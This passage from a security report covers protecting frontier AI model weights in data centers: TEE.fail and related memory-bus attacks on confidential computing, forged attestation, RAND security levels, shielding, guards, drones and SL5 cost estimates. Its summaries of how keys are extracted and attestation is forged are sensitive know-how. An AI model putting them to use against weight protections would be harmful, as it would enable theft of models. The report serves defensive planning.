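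KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. One of the universities warns that data-center maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the interposers used in the two earlier attacks, which is consistent with the prices given for those attacks.

The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most because it works on newer servers. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000 and consider it within reach of hobbyists, whereas earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. The attack exploits a trade-off in how the processors encrypt memory. Intel's earlier design used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel switched to a method that always encrypts the same data in the same way.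 An observer can't read the data directly but can recognize patterns, which the researchers used to work out secret keys.

This technique is poorly suited to copying weights directly. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the technique relies on a dictionary of predictable data. A typical 16-byte block of encrypted memory would hold eight two-byte weights, and the same eight values will rarely recur. A thief would do better to steal a key and use it to decrypt the model. The researchers extracted several kinds of keys, but they did not demonstrate the theft of a frontier model.

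Intel and AMD responded by restating the limits of their products. Intel said the attack remained out of scope and told the researchers an update to the processor's internal code couldn't fix the encryption. AMD didn't plan a fix either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

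The companies' position is defensible because they designed these processors for data centers that already keep strangers away from the servers. But AMD sometimes goes further than its threat model requires. In December 2025, it released updates against a different attack that also needs physical access (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

TEE.fail requires both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A bribed technician would therefore need an accomplice or a stolen administrator password. But a host that runs the machines already has both kinds of access, which is the situation Habryka worried about. Confidential Bare Metal should make the attack harder by putting the developer in charge of the environment.

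Given these results, RAND's 2024 scores for breaking hardware protections also look too low. RAND was considering specialist attacks on the chips themselves, but the memory attacks leave the chip intact and cost no more than RAND's scale budgets for an amateur. A planner should assume that an OC3 group with an insider could carry out a memory attack.

### A forged report works from anywhere

With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestation reports, although the processor had all its security updates and full trusted status. With this key, they could sign false reports for any machine. By presenting a genuine report from a different computer's accelerator, they also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection.

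A thief might therefore not need to enter the data center. He could buy a server, extract its key in his own workshop, and use the key to pose as a protected machine entitled to the weights. He would still have to get past the developer's network defenses and access controls to obtain the encrypted weights and reach the service that releases their decryption key.

As one remedy, Chuang and colleagues discuss releasing secrets only to specific processors known to be in secure places. The 27,500-server campus from earlier would need a list of tens of thousands of processors, which someone would have to update whenever a technician replaced one. The list would stop the thief in the workshop, but not a technician who tampers with a listed server. It is also only as reliable as the building's security, so a developer can't use it to justify weaker guards and locks.

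Physical protection can't make up for every flaw in the chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root secret behind the keys the processors use to prove their identity. Milan is an older line, but security guards would not detect a software-only attack like this on any generation.

### What RAND and the SL5 Standard require of the hardware

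RAND's SL4 requires processors that withstand physical attack. Intel and AMD don't claim that theirs do, so a developer can't meet the requirement just by switching on confidential mode. The developer would need either to add protection around the server, such as a sealed, alarmed enclosure, or to use a different kind of machine.

Thiergart and colleagues set more detailed requirements for accelerators in a Weight Enclave. The table compares some of them with what NVIDIA documents:

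| Requirement in the SL5 Standard | Blackwell | Rubin rack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip can prove its identity and firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Up to eight | 72 |
| The accelerator itself controls what the host can read | No, this depends on the CPU | Not stated |
| Tamper protection for compute cores and memory | Excludes sophisticated attacks | Not stated |

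Tamper protection is probably the hardest of these to achieve. Thiergart and colleagues want protection for every part of the chip that holds decrypted data, not just the small area that stores keys. A chip that detects tampering might erase its sensitive data. They also want protection during design and manufacturing, because a backdoor added at the factory could bypass the other protections.

Even a chip that nobody can open would still carry out instructions from approved software. An attacker who controls the host might combine several harmless-looking operations into one that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator doesn't have to trust the CPU and uses its own firmware to check the sequence of operations. Another option is to allow only larger blocks of code verified in advance.

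Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for SL5 sites in 2028 or 2029. New security features take years to develop, so developers have to tell chipmakers which ones they need while the chips are still being designed.

### Which building controls could relax

Suppose a future accelerator met all these requirements and independent testers failed to break it. Some physical controls would then matter less, mainly those that keep a thief from touching the machines:

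| Control | Could it relax? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on outside technicians | Yes, for replacing sealed units | The technician never handles decrypted weights. |
| Separate room | Partly | Neighbors could reach only encrypted data, but could still damage the machines. |
| Weekly hardware inspections | Partly | The chip would detect some tampering itself. |
| Exit searches | Partly | Stolen drives would be useless without the key, but authorized staff could still misuse their access. |
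| Shielding | No | The chip still leaks signals while it computes. |
| Delivery checks | No | Someone could alter the hardware before it arrives. |
| Guards for power and cooling | No | A saboteur doesn't need to read the weights. |

The savings could be considerable at a large campus. Moving from weekly to monthly inspections would cut the number of inspectors by about three quarters. If outside technicians could replace sealed units, the developer would also need fewer of its own trusted staff for repairs. But leaving a separate room or shielding out of a new building would be risky, because it would mean relying on chips that don't exist yet.

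Sabotage is the clearest case where better chips are not enough. NVIDIA's protections exclude denial of service because no chip can stop its host from cutting the power or the network. Confidential computing makes some quiet tampering harder by detecting changes to data on the encrypted links, but it can't detect whether someone corrupted the training data before encrypting it.

The infrastructure that runs the model is also a target. NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated in October that an attacker who compromises AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without conventional security tools detecting it, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). Eclypsium has an interest in this result because it sells products against such attacks, but NVIDIA had less reason to exaggerate the danger to its own customers.

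Protected chips might help most when guards can't stop an attacker, such as when soldiers seize a data center. NVIDIA's accelerators already lose their temporary encryption keys when reset. If the operator shut the site down before the soldiers reached the racks, and the keys to the stored weights were in another country, the soldiers would find only encrypted copies. If the machines were still running when the soldiers arrived, the security of the weights would depend on how well the chips withstood long, uninterrupted attacks by a state.

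## Upgrading a commercial site in order

Accelerators that can resist a skilled attacker may not be available in time, so a developer that wants more protection soon has to improve the building's security. It can start with changes that require only a signed agreement or a new procedure, and leave construction until last.

| Upgrade | Level it serves | Can a working site add it? | How failure would show |
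| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms and inspection rights | SL3 and above | Yes, most easily at signing or renewal | The host delays a visit or can't produce last night's entry log |
| Dedicated machines | SL3 | Yes | Serial numbers don't match the developer's list |
| Sweeps and device bans | SL3 for sweeps, SL4 for bans | Yes | Searchers miss dummy devices that testers planted |
| Separate room or hall | SL4 | Usually, if power and cooling allow | A test program inside reaches the internet |
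| Dedicated guard force | SL3, with armed guards at SL5 | Yes, with the landlord's consent | Testers get in, or guards respond late |
| Enclosed and shielded zone | SL5 | Rarely without emptying the hall | A receiver outside picks up a test signal |

These upgrades are ordered by difficulty rather than by RAND's security levels. At SL3, RAND already calls for guards who don't work for the building's owner, so a developer aiming only for SL3 needs those guards but can skip the separate room.

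### Upgrades that leave the walls alone

Contract terms come first because most later steps need the landlord's consent. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) advises tenants of secure space to specify in the lease who maintains the space, get future upgrades approved in advance, and negotiate a right to leave if the building can't be upgraded. A developer should also ask for entry logs, unannounced inspections and the right to reject individual guards or contractors.

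A customer has the most leverage before it signs a contract. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends involving security staff before anyone buys land or signs a lease, partly so that they can consider current and future neighbors. In *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), the UK government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises giving customers security details under a nondisclosure agreement when a contract goes out to tender.

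Dedicated machines are a standard cloud product. The developer should also use them to hold encryption keys and checkpoints, which are easy to forget. RAND suggests catching anyone who explores these machines by leaving a fake copy of the weights where no employee has reason to open it, though many experts doubt that such traps work.

Sweeps and device bans remain necessary even if the network has no outside connection. RAND cites a review in which the security company ESET examined 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them, and many ran for years before anyone noticed.

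Testers can measure how well a sweep works by hiding dummy devices for the team to find. A small test can overstate the team's skill, because a team that misses a quarter of all devices would still find ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The developer should repeat the test and vary the hiding places.

Creating a separate room requires some construction, but not much if the building already has several halls. NPSA recommends grilles on any duct large enough for a person and mesh on smaller ducts through which someone could pass material out of the secure area. Many of these smaller ducts are wide enough for a drive containing model weights.

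For an isolated room, RAND's SL4 includes running a program inside the room that continually tries to contact the internet. Many Secret and Top Secret government networks run such tests, and one expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred on them about 300 times a year. A developer that reports none in its first year should probably check that the test works before concluding that the room is isolated.

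A dedicated guard force can start work without any construction, but the landlord's guards will usually keep control of the outer gate. The two forces need a written agreement on who answers which alarm. The best test of whether they can meet the SL5 Standard's five-minute limit is to set off unannounced alarms at night at the door farthest from the guard post.

### Shielding an old hall or building a new one

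Adding a shield to a working hall is much harder, because the metal has to run through the walls, ceiling and doors without a gap. Stolley and colleagues warn that this kind of retrofit may cost more than a complete rebuild and that nobody can use the space during the work. Their warning is about secure space in general, and a server hall would probably be even harder to retrofit.

Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* adds that builders must often remove the existing walls entirely, and that the converted facility may still fail accreditation. Armag sells purpose-built units, so it benefits from discouraging conversions, but the lawyers agree with it about the downtime.

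An old hall also has an unknown history. DoD's *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), the US military's design criteria for SCIFs, forbids awarding a construction contract before an official has approved a security plan. US companies must design and build the facility using US citizens or permanent residents, unless the official approves safeguards for using others. During planning, when changes are still cheap, a specialist reviews the risk that signals could leak from the facility. Commercial halls are usually built without these controls, so someone could have hidden a device inside a wall years before the developer moved in. The developer doesn't need government accreditation for SL5, but it would inherit that risk.

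The SCIF rules are also changing. Stolley and colleagues describe a 2025 update that calls for much heavier shielding, which DAVIS Construction (2025) puts at 40 decibels or more from 10 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. In May 2026, the government withdrew its requirement that contractors file compliance plans, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*. An older version, 1.5.1, remains in force, but a coming revision may apply to existing facilities. A developer that shields a building now should therefore leave some margin. The SL5 Standard's 100 decibels for racks would be ample, since it lets through a millionth of the power that 40 decibels does.

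Cushman & Wakefield expects planning, construction and accreditation to take 12 to 24 months or longer. A retrofit is least disruptive between chip generations, when the operator empties the hall and replaces much of the cooling anyway.

Shielding can fail without anyone noticing, because a spy who records leaked signals leaves no trace. Before the site opens, independent testers measure how much of a signal gets through the shielding, and inspectors check the seams, grounding and sealant. Both checks need repeating, because door seals wear out and a single hole drilled during electrical work can defeat the shielding.

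For most campuses, a new hall next to the old ones is probably the better option. The developer can keep the old halls running, move the weights once the new one passes its tests, and then use the old halls for less sensitive work. The US Department of Energy also chose new construction for a classified data center in 2025, but it did so because its existing buildings didn't have enough power, cooling or space (*CX-034617*, 2025).

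Starting small also helps. Nevo proposes that the government first assess existing government and commercial sites for retrofit, then build pilot sites that only run finished models, and then build at full scale. The pilot sites would also train staff and could house a model found after training to need the strongest protection. A private developer could follow the same order with a single hall.

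### How much to enclose

The SL5 Standard leaves open whether the machines with access to weights need their own racks, room or building. The answer depends partly on the attacker. NPSA recommends putting barriers and detectors as close to the asset as possible to protect against espionage. For a forcible attack, it recommends detecting the attacker early and delaying him until guards arrive, which requires distance between the outer boundary and the asset. A site that faces both threats therefore needs one boundary close to the machines and another farther out.

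A rough calculation shows what changes with the size of the tight boundary. The campus described earlier has 27,500 servers in about 3,400 racks. The calculation assumes three square meters of floor per rack (including aisles), six-meter ceilings, and one optical link per chip that leaves the rack.

| What the shield encloses | Metal surface | Length of door seals | Data links crossing the shield |
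| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each rack separately | 32,000 square meters | 38 kilometers | About 220,000 |
| Eight rooms | 27,000 square meters | 200 meters | Perhaps tens of thousands |
| One building | 23,000 square meters | 50 meters | Only the lines to the outside |

Doors matter much more than the amount of metal when choosing between shielding individual racks and shielding the whole building. Every seal can leak, and technicians would have to open a shielded rack for most repairs. In a shielded building, they can open the racks without breaking the outer shield.

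The data links matter even more for training. Limiting the data that leaves each rack would stop a training run, but limiting the data that leaves the building would barely affect it. When a site runs a finished model, a whole copy may fit in one rack, and only its text output has to leave. A shielded rack could therefore suit a small site that serves a model, but a training site needs at least a shielded room and probably a shielded building.

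But a larger boundary increases the number of people who must enter it. If the shielded building also contains the pumps, batteries and switchgear, then the electricians, cooling technicians and fire inspectors all need escorts. Putting this equipment in adjoining rooms with their own outside doors keeps most of these people away from the servers. If the boundary is the whole campus, it also includes construction crews and delivery drivers, and vetting them all to the same standard would be unworkable while the site is still growing. A fence can't block radio signals, though it keeps eavesdroppers farther away.

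Cooling pipes have to cross the shield in every version to carry heat out. A metal pipe blocks radio waves below a cutoff frequency, which rises as the pipe gets narrower. For a round pipe filled with air, the cutoff in gigahertz is about 17.6 divided by the diameter in centimeters. ETS-Lindgren (2026), which makes such fittings, lists 13.8 gigahertz for a half-inch pipe and 3.5 for a two-inch pipe. Of the two, only the half-inch pipe can block everything up to 10 gigahertz, the top of the range in the SL5 Standard. To weaken 10-gigahertz waves by 100 decibels, it has to be about six centimeters long.

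A half-inch pipe carries about 10 kilowatts of heat, roughly the output of one eight-chip server, when its water flows at two meters per second and warms by 10 degrees Celsius. The campus would need about 27,500 of these pipes in each direction wherever it drew the boundary. Spaced two centimeters apart, the incoming pipes would all fit in an 11-square-meter metal plate. The contents list of WBDG's *Section 13 49 30*, a US construction specification for shielding, includes such arrays for both pipes and air ducts.

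Water in a pipe lowers the pipe's cutoff frequency to as little as a ninth of its value in air. Water also absorbs microwaves, so a longer pipe can compensate, but testers should measure the wall's shielding with the coolant running.

With a building-sized shield, the operator can put these crossings in a few places that guards can inspect. Adamo Security's *What does the Tech Spec say about penetrations in SCIFs and SAPFs?* explains that the SCIF specification sets no maximum number of penetrations, though builders should keep them to a minimum. Optical fiber is easy to bring through a narrow metal tube because glass doesn't conduct electrical signals.

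Power is harder to filter. At 10 kilowatts per server, the campus draws 275 megawatts, or about 400,000 amperes at 400 volts. Bringing it in at 13,800 volts cuts the current through the filters to about 11,500 amperes, but then the transformers and the electricians who service them have to be inside.

Thiergart and colleagues currently ask for both a shielded zone and shielded racks wherever machines process protected models. If they settle on a weaker specification for the racks, the zone and racks could provide the shielding together, because the decibels of nested shields roughly add up. A building with 40 decibels of shielding around racks with 60 would provide close to 100 in total, and the racks would be much easier to maintain.

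### Cloud regions for US classified work

Hyperscalers already build to some of these rules. According to Amazon, AWS opened the first isolated commercial cloud for classified work in 2014, at the Top Secret level, and added a Secret region in 2017. It now has two regions at each level. AWS (2025) says the data centers in its newest region, Secret-West, were designed, built and accredited to the intelligence community's directives, which include ICD 705.

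The regions are physically separate from AWS's commercial cloud, and the Top Secret ones have no internet connection, as heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* reports. No hyperscaler documents isolation this strong for its ordinary regions.

RAND's SL5 requires protection equivalent to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, so AWS's Top Secret regions are a better precedent than its Secret cloud. The AWS page on the Secret cloud cites Impact Level 6, which only goes up to Secret, and ICD 503, which covers computer systems rather than physical construction. Amazon doesn't publish how thick the walls of the Top Secret regions are, how well they block signals or how many guards there are, so outsiders have to rely on the government's approval. That approval is stronger evidence than a developer's own certificate because the government is protecting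 its own secrets.

Microsoft, Google and Oracle compete for the same work. According to TeckNexus, all three take part in the Defense Department's joint cloud contract. Microsoft has offered a Top Secret version of Azure since 2021, and Oracle runs isolated regions for national security customers. Google sells an isolated version of its cloud that customers can install in their own buildings. None of the three has published the power capacity of its classified sites, so Amazon's plans are the only useful guide to the size of such sites.

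Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for government AI and supercomputing, with construction to begin in 2026. In July 2026, an AWS executive still described it as a goal, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

The total capacity is about the same as that of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, but Amazon will spread it across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud handles unclassified work and doesn't need SCIFs. If Amazon divided the capacity equally among six regions with three availability zones each, each zone would get about 72 megawatts, one-seventeenth of Colossus 2's capacity. The real division may be less even, but there is no public evidence of a single accredited site of a gigawatt.

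The classified regions are therefore good evidence that a hyperscaler can run finished models in an accredited building, and Amazon lists Claude among the models it offers to agencies there. They are weaker evidence that a hyperscaler can train models in such a building, because training needs one very large cluster. A government sponsor also sets the rules for these regions and inspects the work. AWS has opened its Secret cloud to companies with classified contracts, but a developer without such a contract would presumably have to commission its own building.

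### Vehicles, explosives and drones

An enclosed server hall is of little use if an attacker can destroy the cooling plant next to it. The military's minimum building standards don't solve this problem, because they are meant to protect the people inside. A hall with few occupants could meet the standards and still lose all its chillers.

Vehicle barriers are easy to add to a working site if there is room. Manufacturers rate them by the weight and speed of the truck they stop, and speed matters most. The same truck carries 2.8 times as much energy at 50 miles per hour as at 30, so a bend in the approach road that slows trucks can help as much as a heavier barrier. The common failure is that staff leave the gate open during a busy delivery.

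Distance is also the cheapest protection against explosives. An attacker needs roughly eight times as much explosive to produce the same peak pressure from twice as far away. An operator can move a parking lot or a checkpoint outward, but can seldom strengthen a finished roof, because the columns and foundations limit how much weight the roof can carry, so a developer that wants a concrete roof has to order it before construction.

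Roofs and equipment yards are the weak point against drones, as the strikes on AWS showed. Chillers need open air, so an operator can't enclose them. It can put concrete walls between them, spread them around the site, and keep enough spare capacity to keep running if it loses one group. Steel mesh may stop a small drone from reaching the equipment but won't stop a large one. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around some of its most important transformers, which are slow to replace. To test the layout, the operator can switch off one group of chillers or one power feed and see whether the servers keep running.

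The control systems for power and cooling also need protection. NPSA asks whether these systems connect to customers' networks and whether staff operate them from a secure area instead of the reception desk. It also recommends locking and monitoring the covers of underground cable pits, which are often outside the area protected by the building's alarms.

Drones can spy as well as attack. A drone that lands on the roof with a radio receiver removes most of the benefit of a distant fence. Guards should include the roof in their sweeps, and designers should shield it as heavily as they would if the fence were close.

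US law gives private operators few ways to stop a drone. Shooting one down can be a felony because the law treats drones as aircraft, and jamming a drone's radio link is also illegal. In 2020, the Justice Department and three other agencies warned companies that using some drone detectors could violate wiretapping laws if the detectors read the signals between a drone and its pilot. Detecting drones with radar, cameras or microphones carries less legal risk. The departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security may disable drones at certain sites. In December 2025, Congress extended similar powers to trained state and local police, but not to private guards.

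A private operator can therefore detect a drone, move people to shelter, call the police and search for the pilot. This may be enough against a hobbyist or a slow surveillance flight. An attack drone flying at 180 kilometers per hour would arrive 100 seconds after radar detected it five kilometers away, so police could stop it only if they were already at the site with the right equipment.

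## What state-level protection would cost at a gigawatt campus

Developers can't buy much protection against attack drones, but they can buy most of the other physical measures meant to stop a state, such as shielded walls, vestibules and guards. These would cost very roughly $120 million to $410 million for one server hall on a gigawatt campus, or about $3 billion to $10 billion for all the buildings on the campus. The totals are this report's own estimates, based on published prices where any exist and on guesses elsewhere, and they could easily be off by a factor of two.

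### A gigawatt campus in numbers

OpenAI's campus in Abilene is a convenient reference because it is nearly complete and its eight buildings have the same power capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion, including chips, and estimates that the last two buildings began operating around November 1, 2026. The computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* gives a total of 1.2 gigawatts, which includes cooling and other overheads, and a floor area of about four million square feet.

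Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 has 50,000 accelerators, and a regulatory filing lists four data halls in Building 2. If all eight buildings are alike and each rack holds 72 accelerators, the campus divides up like this:

| | Campus | One building | One hall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power for computing | 824 MW | 103 MW | 26 MW |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion | $3.9 billion | About $1 billion |
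| Floor area | 372,000 square meters | About 46,000 | About 11,400 |
| Accelerators | 400,000 | 50,000 | 12,500 |
| Racks | About 5,560 | About 690 | About 170 |

Abilene's cost works out to $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, slightly less than the typical $44 billion given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that typical figure.

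Land area is less certain. The Stargate campus in neighboring Shackelford County will have ten buildings. Epoch AI gives its area as 1,200 acres, but a fact sheet from Rep. Arrington's office (2025) gives 700. The estimate uses 700 acres (2.8 square kilometers) for the low case and 1,200 acres (4.9 square kilometers) for the high case.

### Published estimates of the cost of SL5

Nevo appears to have published the only cost figure for SL5. He wrote that full-scale SL5 facilities, which the government would own and run with private partners, would need "tens of billions in funding", but he did not explain how he arrived at this. Abilene cost $31 billion without any known state-level protection, so most of his figure is probably for chips, power and ordinary construction. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how much the security itself would add.

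Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for SL4. A credible price for SL4 or SL5 would require a detailed design. In August 2026, RAND recommended producing one as the next step for its SL5 sites that run finished models.

### The price of a protected square meter

The best public guide to the extra cost of a SCIF is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), which expired in 2014. It shows how much each requirement adds to the price of an ordinary office building. Planners add up several factors and multiply the sum by the building's base price.

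For a large SCIF in the United States that does not need radio shielding, the construction factors are 0.3 for size, 0.3 for soundproofing and 0.1 for labor, so the SCIF rules add 70% to the base price. If the SCIF needs shielding, a factor of 1.0 replaces the 0.3 for soundproofing, and the increase rises to 140%.

The Army Corps counts security administration separately, including a team that watches construction so that nobody builds a listening device into a wall. For a large shielded SCIF, security administration adds 90% of the base price where the threat of technical spying is low or medium, and 130% where it is critical.

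The Army Corps uses a base price of $252.40 per square foot in its worked example. If construction prices have doubled since 2012, that would be about $5,400 per square meter today.

| Added cost per square meter of floor | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCIF construction without shielding | $3,800 | $3,800 |
| Radio shielding | $3,800 | $7,600 |
| Security administration | $4,900 | $7,100 |
| Total | $12,500 | $18,500 |

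The high case doubles the price of shielding because the Army Corps may have assumed weaker shielding than the SL5 Standard's 100 decibels. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, explains that the usual SCIF wall, with foil between layers of drywall, cannot meet the NSA specification behind that figure. Meeting it takes metal on all six sides, with better doors and filters. A server hall also needs far more openings for power and cooling than an office does.

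Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a more recent average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, or about $3,800 to $10,800 per square meter, which suggests that these prices are in the right range. The low case is $7,600 per square meter before security administration, and the high case is $11,400. But Area Development's price seems to cover the whole room, while the Army Corps counts only the extra cost, so the estimate may be somewhat high.

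### How many guards the site needs

A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, sickness and training raise this to about five.

The number of guard posts depends partly on the SL5 Standard's five-minute alarm response. If guards need one minute to leave their station and another to pass through a vestibule, they have three minutes to travel. In that time they can cover 500 meters on foot at 10 kilometers per hour, or 1.5 kilometers in a vehicle at 30 kilometers per hour.

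Guards usually have to go around buildings instead of straight across the site. If every route follows a rectangular grid, the ground a guard can reach from a station is a diamond with an area of twice the square of the travel distance. That area is half a square kilometer on foot and 4.5 square kilometers by vehicle, so two stations with vehicles can cover the 700-acre site, including the corners. If construction traffic blocks the roads and guards have to go on foot, the 1,200-acre site needs about ten stations.

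The estimate assumes two guards at each gate and building entrance, and four in each response team. Each guard costs $120,000 to $180,000 a year, including training, equipment and supervision. Both the number of guards at each entrance and the cost per guard are guesses.

| Posts staffed around the clock | Hall, low | Hall, high | Campus, low | Campus, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gates and building entrances | 2 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
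| Control room and patrols | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Response teams | 4 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Total posts | 8 | 16 | 33 | 90 |
| Guards employed | 40 | 80 | 165 | 450 |
| Cost per year | $5 million | $14 million | $20 million | $81 million |

### The total for one hall and for the campus

The remaining assumptions are:

- **Floor area.** The low cases enclose half the floor and leave most of the power and cooling equipment outside the shield. The high cases enclose all of it.
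- **Racks.** The high cases include the shielded racks that Thiergart and colleagues currently ask for, at a guessed $200,000 each. The low cases assume that the final standard accepts the room's shielding alone.
- **Perimeter.** Fences, sensors, lighting and vehicle barriers cost a guessed $1,500 to $10,000 per meter. A fence around the building that contains the protected hall is 1.5 kilometers long, and one around a square campus is 6.7 to 8.8 kilometers.
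- **Design and contingency.** The military's construction pricing guide, from DoD (2026), adds 9% for planning and design and then 5% for contingencies, or about 14% together.
- **Guards as a one-time cost.** In its model of a one-gigawatt data center, Epoch AI turns the cost of a building into an annual cost by multiplying it by 0.13. Dividing the guards' annual cost by 0.13 does the reverse.

| | Hall, low | Hall, high | Campus, low | Campus, high |
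| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCIF construction and room shielding | $71 million | $211 million | $2,325 million | $6,882 million |
| Shielded racks | – | $35 million | – | $1,111 million |
| Perimeter | $2 million | $15 million | $10 million | $88 million |
| Design and contingency | $11 million | $38 million | $337 million | $1,168 million |
| Guards | $37 million | $111 million | $152 million | $623 million |
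| **Total** | **$121 million** | **$410 million** | **$2.8 billion** | **$9.9 billion** |
| Share of the campus's capital cost | 0.4% | 1.3% | 9% | 32% |
| Equivalent delay to the whole campus | 10 days | 33 days | 7 months | 2.2 years |

The last row uses a financial model by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a typical 100-megawatt US data center a year late costs about $550 million over its lifetime, which is more than the cost of doubling its electricity price. Scaling that estimate to 824 megawatts gives a cost of about $12 million per day of delay. The row is a rough guide because Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust their model's trends more than its figures.

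Enclosing one hall would add between 12% and 42% to the cost of that hall, though the expense would be small compared with the cost of the whole campus. If the security work delayed only that hall, a year's delay would cost about $140 million, more than the low-case cost of protecting it.

Enclosed floor area affects the cost estimate most. In the high case for the campus, leaving half the floor outside the shield would lower the estimate by $3.9 billion. Using the low price per square meter instead would lower it by about $2.6 billion, and dropping the shielded racks would lower it by $1.3 billion.

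Even the low case for the campus may enclose far more space than the racks need. It allows 33 square meters per rack, while the earlier comparison of shielded racks, rooms and buildings allowed only three for each rack and its share of the aisle. At three square meters per rack, the low case would fall to about $400 million, or 1.3% of the capital cost. That layout may be impossible because networking and cooling equipment also needs space near the racks, but it shows how much a developer could save by deciding where the shield goes before an architect draws the building.

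The campus figures are far above what Dunton reports for many data centers, which spend 5% or less of their build budget, excluding servers, on security. At Abilene, 5% of the non-server budget would be about $500 million if servers make up the usual two-thirds or so of the capital cost.

The physical part of SL4 would cost much less because it does not require SCIF construction or full shielding. In the estimate for one hall, guards and perimeter works come to $39 million in the low case and $126 million in the high case, and SL4 would add some solid walls and doors. For a hall that is already a separate room, the total would probably be in the tens of millions or low hundreds of millions.

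### How the guard force compares with a nuclear plant's

US nuclear power plants are a useful check because they must already be able to withstand an armed attack, and RAND has studied the industry's security rules for lessons about AI. Federal rules require at least ten armed responders at a plant at all times. Staffing each post continuously takes about five people, so a plant needs about 50 responders to meet that minimum.

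Actual guard forces are larger. After the attacks of September 2001, the plants expanded them to about 9,000 officers at just over 60 sites, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group. That averages nearly 150 per site, close to the 165 guards in the low case for the campus. At the assumed cost per guard, a force of that size would cost $18 million to $27 million a year.

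The high case has about three times as many guards as the average nuclear plant, mostly because it needs ten response stations. A nuclear plant keeps its most important equipment in a compact area, while a gigawatt campus has eight or ten large buildings spread over several square kilometers. Grouping the protected halls in one or two buildings would remove the need for most of the extra guards.

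The low case for one hall also appears to have too few guards. It provides four responders at a time, fewer than half the minimum for a nuclear plant. Raising this to ten would take 30 more guards and add about $28 million to the total.

The industry's trade group has also said that plants spent more than $2 billion on security improvements after 2001, or roughly $33 million per site. This falls within the estimated range of $10 million to $88 million for a campus perimeter. The plants were adding to security they already had, so a new campus might cost more to secure.

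A comparison with nuclear plants can't check the estimate's largest item, SCIF construction and shielding, because nuclear plant guards mainly have to prevent sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. Preventing those doesn't require shielding a whole building against radio leaks. Nuclear plants also plan for much weaker attackers than OC5. Regulators expect a plant to stop a small, well-armed group that may have help from an insider, but not a state that spends years preparing the operation.

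A developer could save on guards by building inside a site that already has them. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 22 possible locations, mostly Department of Energy sites. Stargate and Pantex, the Texas plant where the US assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, were among the three that ranked highest, but the report studied energy for AI, not security. Guards and perimeter works make up only about 6 or 7% of the campus totals, so an existing guard force would save more time than money.

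### Costs that construction prices leave out

Idle accelerators could easily cost more than guards. Epoch AI puts the annual cost of owning and running a data center at about $8.5 million per megawatt of computing power, or $7 billion for a campus like Abilene. If slower repairs left an extra 1% of the accelerators idle, the owner would waste about $70 million a year, nearly the cost of the high-case guard force. The lost sales would be larger. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent NVIDIA chips earns nearly $200 million a month at first, so 1% of Abilene's capacity could bring in almost $200 million a year.

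Developers should count the cost of idle chips when they choose security procedures. A measure that saves $10 million a year on guards but keeps half a percent of the chips idle loses money. Extra escorts, spare machines or a second vestibule may pay for themselves if they get technicians to a broken rack sooner.

Closing a working hall for a retrofit also means losing sales. At the same rate, a 26-megawatt hall earns about $50 million a month, so closing it for six months would cost about $300 million in sales, more than twice the low-case price of the protection. The owner could avoid some of this loss by moving the machines to another hall, if it had one with enough power and cooling. The potential loss strengthens the case for building a new hall instead.

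Even a new hall would lose revenue under the SL5 Standard, because it could serve only the developer's own staff, not the public. It could otherwise have earned about $600 million a year from customers, which is more than the entire high-case cost of protecting it. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer close to automating AI research to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so such a developer's real loss would be much smaller.

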